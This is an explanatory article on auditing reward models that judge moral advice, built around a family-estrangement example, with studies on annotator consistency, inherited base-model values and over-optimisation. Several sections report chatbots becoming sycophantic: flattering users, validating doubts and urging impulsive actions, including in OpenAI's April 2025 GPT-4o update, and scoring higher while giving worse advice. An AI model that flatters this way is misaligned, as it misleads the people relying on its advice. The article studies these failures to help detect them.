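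This method needs no new human answers, which is useful because AI now writes some of the answers that researchers buy from crowdworkers. Kilov and colleagues cite one study in which up to 45% of survey submissions involved AI, and another suggesting that contamination of 3% to 7% can distort results. AI could also have written some of a company's held-out labels, in which case the trained model's agreement with them would partly measure its agreement with another chatbot.

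However, stability is weaker evidence than correctness, because a model that overlooked the brother's safety in both versions of a case would pass a test of stability. An auditor of a reward model should therefore make both irrelevant and relevant changes to the sister's message. Mentioning her cat should leave the gap between the two replies' scores roughly unchanged. Mentioning that her brother moved after she followed him home should raise the score of the reply that withholds the search instructions, relative to the one that gives them.

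### Which features earn a higher score

An auditor can also measure which features of a reply raise its score. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked each reply for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a reply's score, holding the prompt and the other features constant.

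Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored a harmless reply 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. After training, it scored the harmless reply 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so good writing could still make up for some harm in a reply.

The model's agreement with people's choices rose from 57% to 74%. Unfamiliar material can't explain the remaining 26%, because the model had trained on this dataset. In 18% of all pairs, it preferred the rejected reply both before and after training. In another 8%, it had agreed with people until training reversed its preference.

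Revel and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing people's choices with GPT-4 Turbo's markings. Where GPT-4 Turbo marked a difference between the replies, its markings matched people's choices on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had right all along, but on only 34% of those it had wrong all along. The people who labelled the second group may have made mistakes, or the two models may share a bias. New annotators could settle this by judging a sample of the disputed pairs, with an option to reject both replies. GPT-4 Turbo marked no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many of the original choices were probably close calls.

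The researchers also had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with people fell to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred reply less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favoring the other reply rose by 13%. This is a reason to test whether reward models for moral advice give similar scores to kind and blunt refusals with the same content.

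"Harmlessness" is too broad a label for auditing the reply to the sister. An auditor would want narrower features, such as whether a reply mentions the brother's wishes or suggests contacting him through a relative. The auditor should also have people check a sample of the markings, since the results depend on them.

### Values that came from the base model

Some of what an auditor finds will have come from the text used to train the underlying language model, rather than from the annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked value-laden questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

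Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma did so for words about love and relationships. In earlier work, one developer had trained a model of each type on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the Gemma version to "Love".

To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. When they used 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed about the same. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference in their experiments, but models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from those built on the other two bases. A pair of models that other researchers had trained by a different method still differed greatly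 after more than 630,000 comparisons.

Few companies will collect 100,000 moral judgments, and even fewer will collect that many carefully considered ones. A small, carefully gathered dataset may therefore leave more of the base model's leanings in place than a large, hastily gathered one. One-word answers are very different from family advice, though, and nobody has shown that a Gemma-based model would favour the sister's wish for reunion over her brother's wish to be left alone. An auditor can find out by training reward models from two different base models on the same labels and comparing their scores for the same moral replies. Because the labels are the same, the annotators can't be the cause of any consistent difference.

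### What optimisation does to quick approval

Even a small error in the reward scores can grow when a company trains a chatbot to maximise them. Suppose the sister asks whether she should turn up at her brother's door. The chatbot can reply vaguely, tell her honestly that he may not want to see her, or flatter her by saying that he will be delighted. These replies have reward scores of 0, 1 and 1.2, but their real values to her are 0, 1 and −1. The flattering reply scores 0.2 more than the honest one because 55 in 100 raters prefer it. Its real value is negative because she may frighten her brother by turning up and lose any chance of a reconciliation.

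Before training, the chatbot gives these replies 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. A smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from that behaviour.

| β | Vague | Honest | Flattering | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 80% | 3% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 93% | 6% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 84% | 16% | 1.03 | 0.68 |
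| 0.05 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 1.12 | −0.17 |

At first, training helps because it replaces vague replies with honest ones. Once the vague replies are gone, the chatbot can raise its score only by flattering more. The average score keeps rising while the advice gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed this pattern using a large reward model in place of human judges. As the researchers optimised against smaller reward models trained on the large model's labels, the large model's scores rose and then fell.

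An auditor can't use the reward model to detect this decline, because the fault is in its scores. The auditor needs people to judge replies from several stages of training, ideally giving them time to think and the relevant facts.

Real preference data favours replies that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that people in the HH-RLHF data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made chatbots less truthful. Telling users what they want to hear is known as sycophancy. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which chatbots supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given.

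An auditor can check whether the reward model favors agreement by writing up a family quarrel twice, once from the sister's side and once from the brother's. For each version, the auditor compares the model's scores for a reply that tells the writer "you were right" and one that doesn't. If "you were right" scores higher both times, the model is probably rewarding agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence is observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both cause the increase in sycophancy. It proposes a constraint that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while otherwise keeping the chatbot as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. The constraint wouldn't remove existing sycophancy, and agreeing with the user is sometimes right.

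### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

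OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later, fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

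The case shows that people can approve of individual replies while the chatbot as a whole gets worse, and that a trial can't detect this if it measures success by the same kind of approval used in training.

The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence about moral judgments. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply to their own message, and users have a stake in being told they are right, while an annotator judging a stranger's quarrel does not. The HH-RLHF workers were also rating replies in their own conversations, so that finding doesn't show how people judge a stranger's quarrel either. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of the thumbs data alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also didn't report asking the same users to reconsider their ratings, so the episode doesn't directly compare first answers with considered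 ones.

### One audit, worked through

Suppose a company trains a reward model on moral questions about families, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 held-out answers. The model gives the higher score to the reply the annotators chose 78% of the time. When annotators answer 400 of the questions again a week later, they repeat their earlier choice 76% of the time.

The 78% shows that the model predicts these annotators' first answers far better than chance. It doesn't show that the answers were right.

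The model agrees with the annotators 78% of the time, while they agree with themselves only 76% of the time. This isn't suspicious, because 76% self-agreement allows a model to match their answers up to 86% of the time, as in the kidney study. So no more than about 8 of the 22 points of disagreement can come from the model's errors. The rest come from annotators changing their answers, and better training on the same labels won't recover them.

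The auditor then divides the answers by whether the person answering has ever broken off contact with a relative. The model matches 82% of the 750 answers from people who haven't, but only 66% of the 250 from people who have. The margin of error on this 16-point gap is about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The second group might be less consistent or more divided, so the auditor checks both. Its members repeat their own answers 76% of the time, like everyone else, and two members agree with each other 74% of the time. A model trained for this group alone could match at least 74% of its answers. The audited model falls at least 8 points short of what such a model could reach, so it is missing something that members of the group tend to agree on.

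The gap doesn't establish which group is right. The auditor reads the disputed pairs and sees that most involve requests to find someone. The second group usually prefers the reply that protects the missing person. Its members may know more about why people hide, or they may be generalising from their own families. The company can show both groups the same facts and each other's reasons, then ask again. Until then, it can claim that the model predicts most annotators' first answers nearly as well as their consistency allows, but it shouldn't use the model to decide what the chatbot tells the sister.
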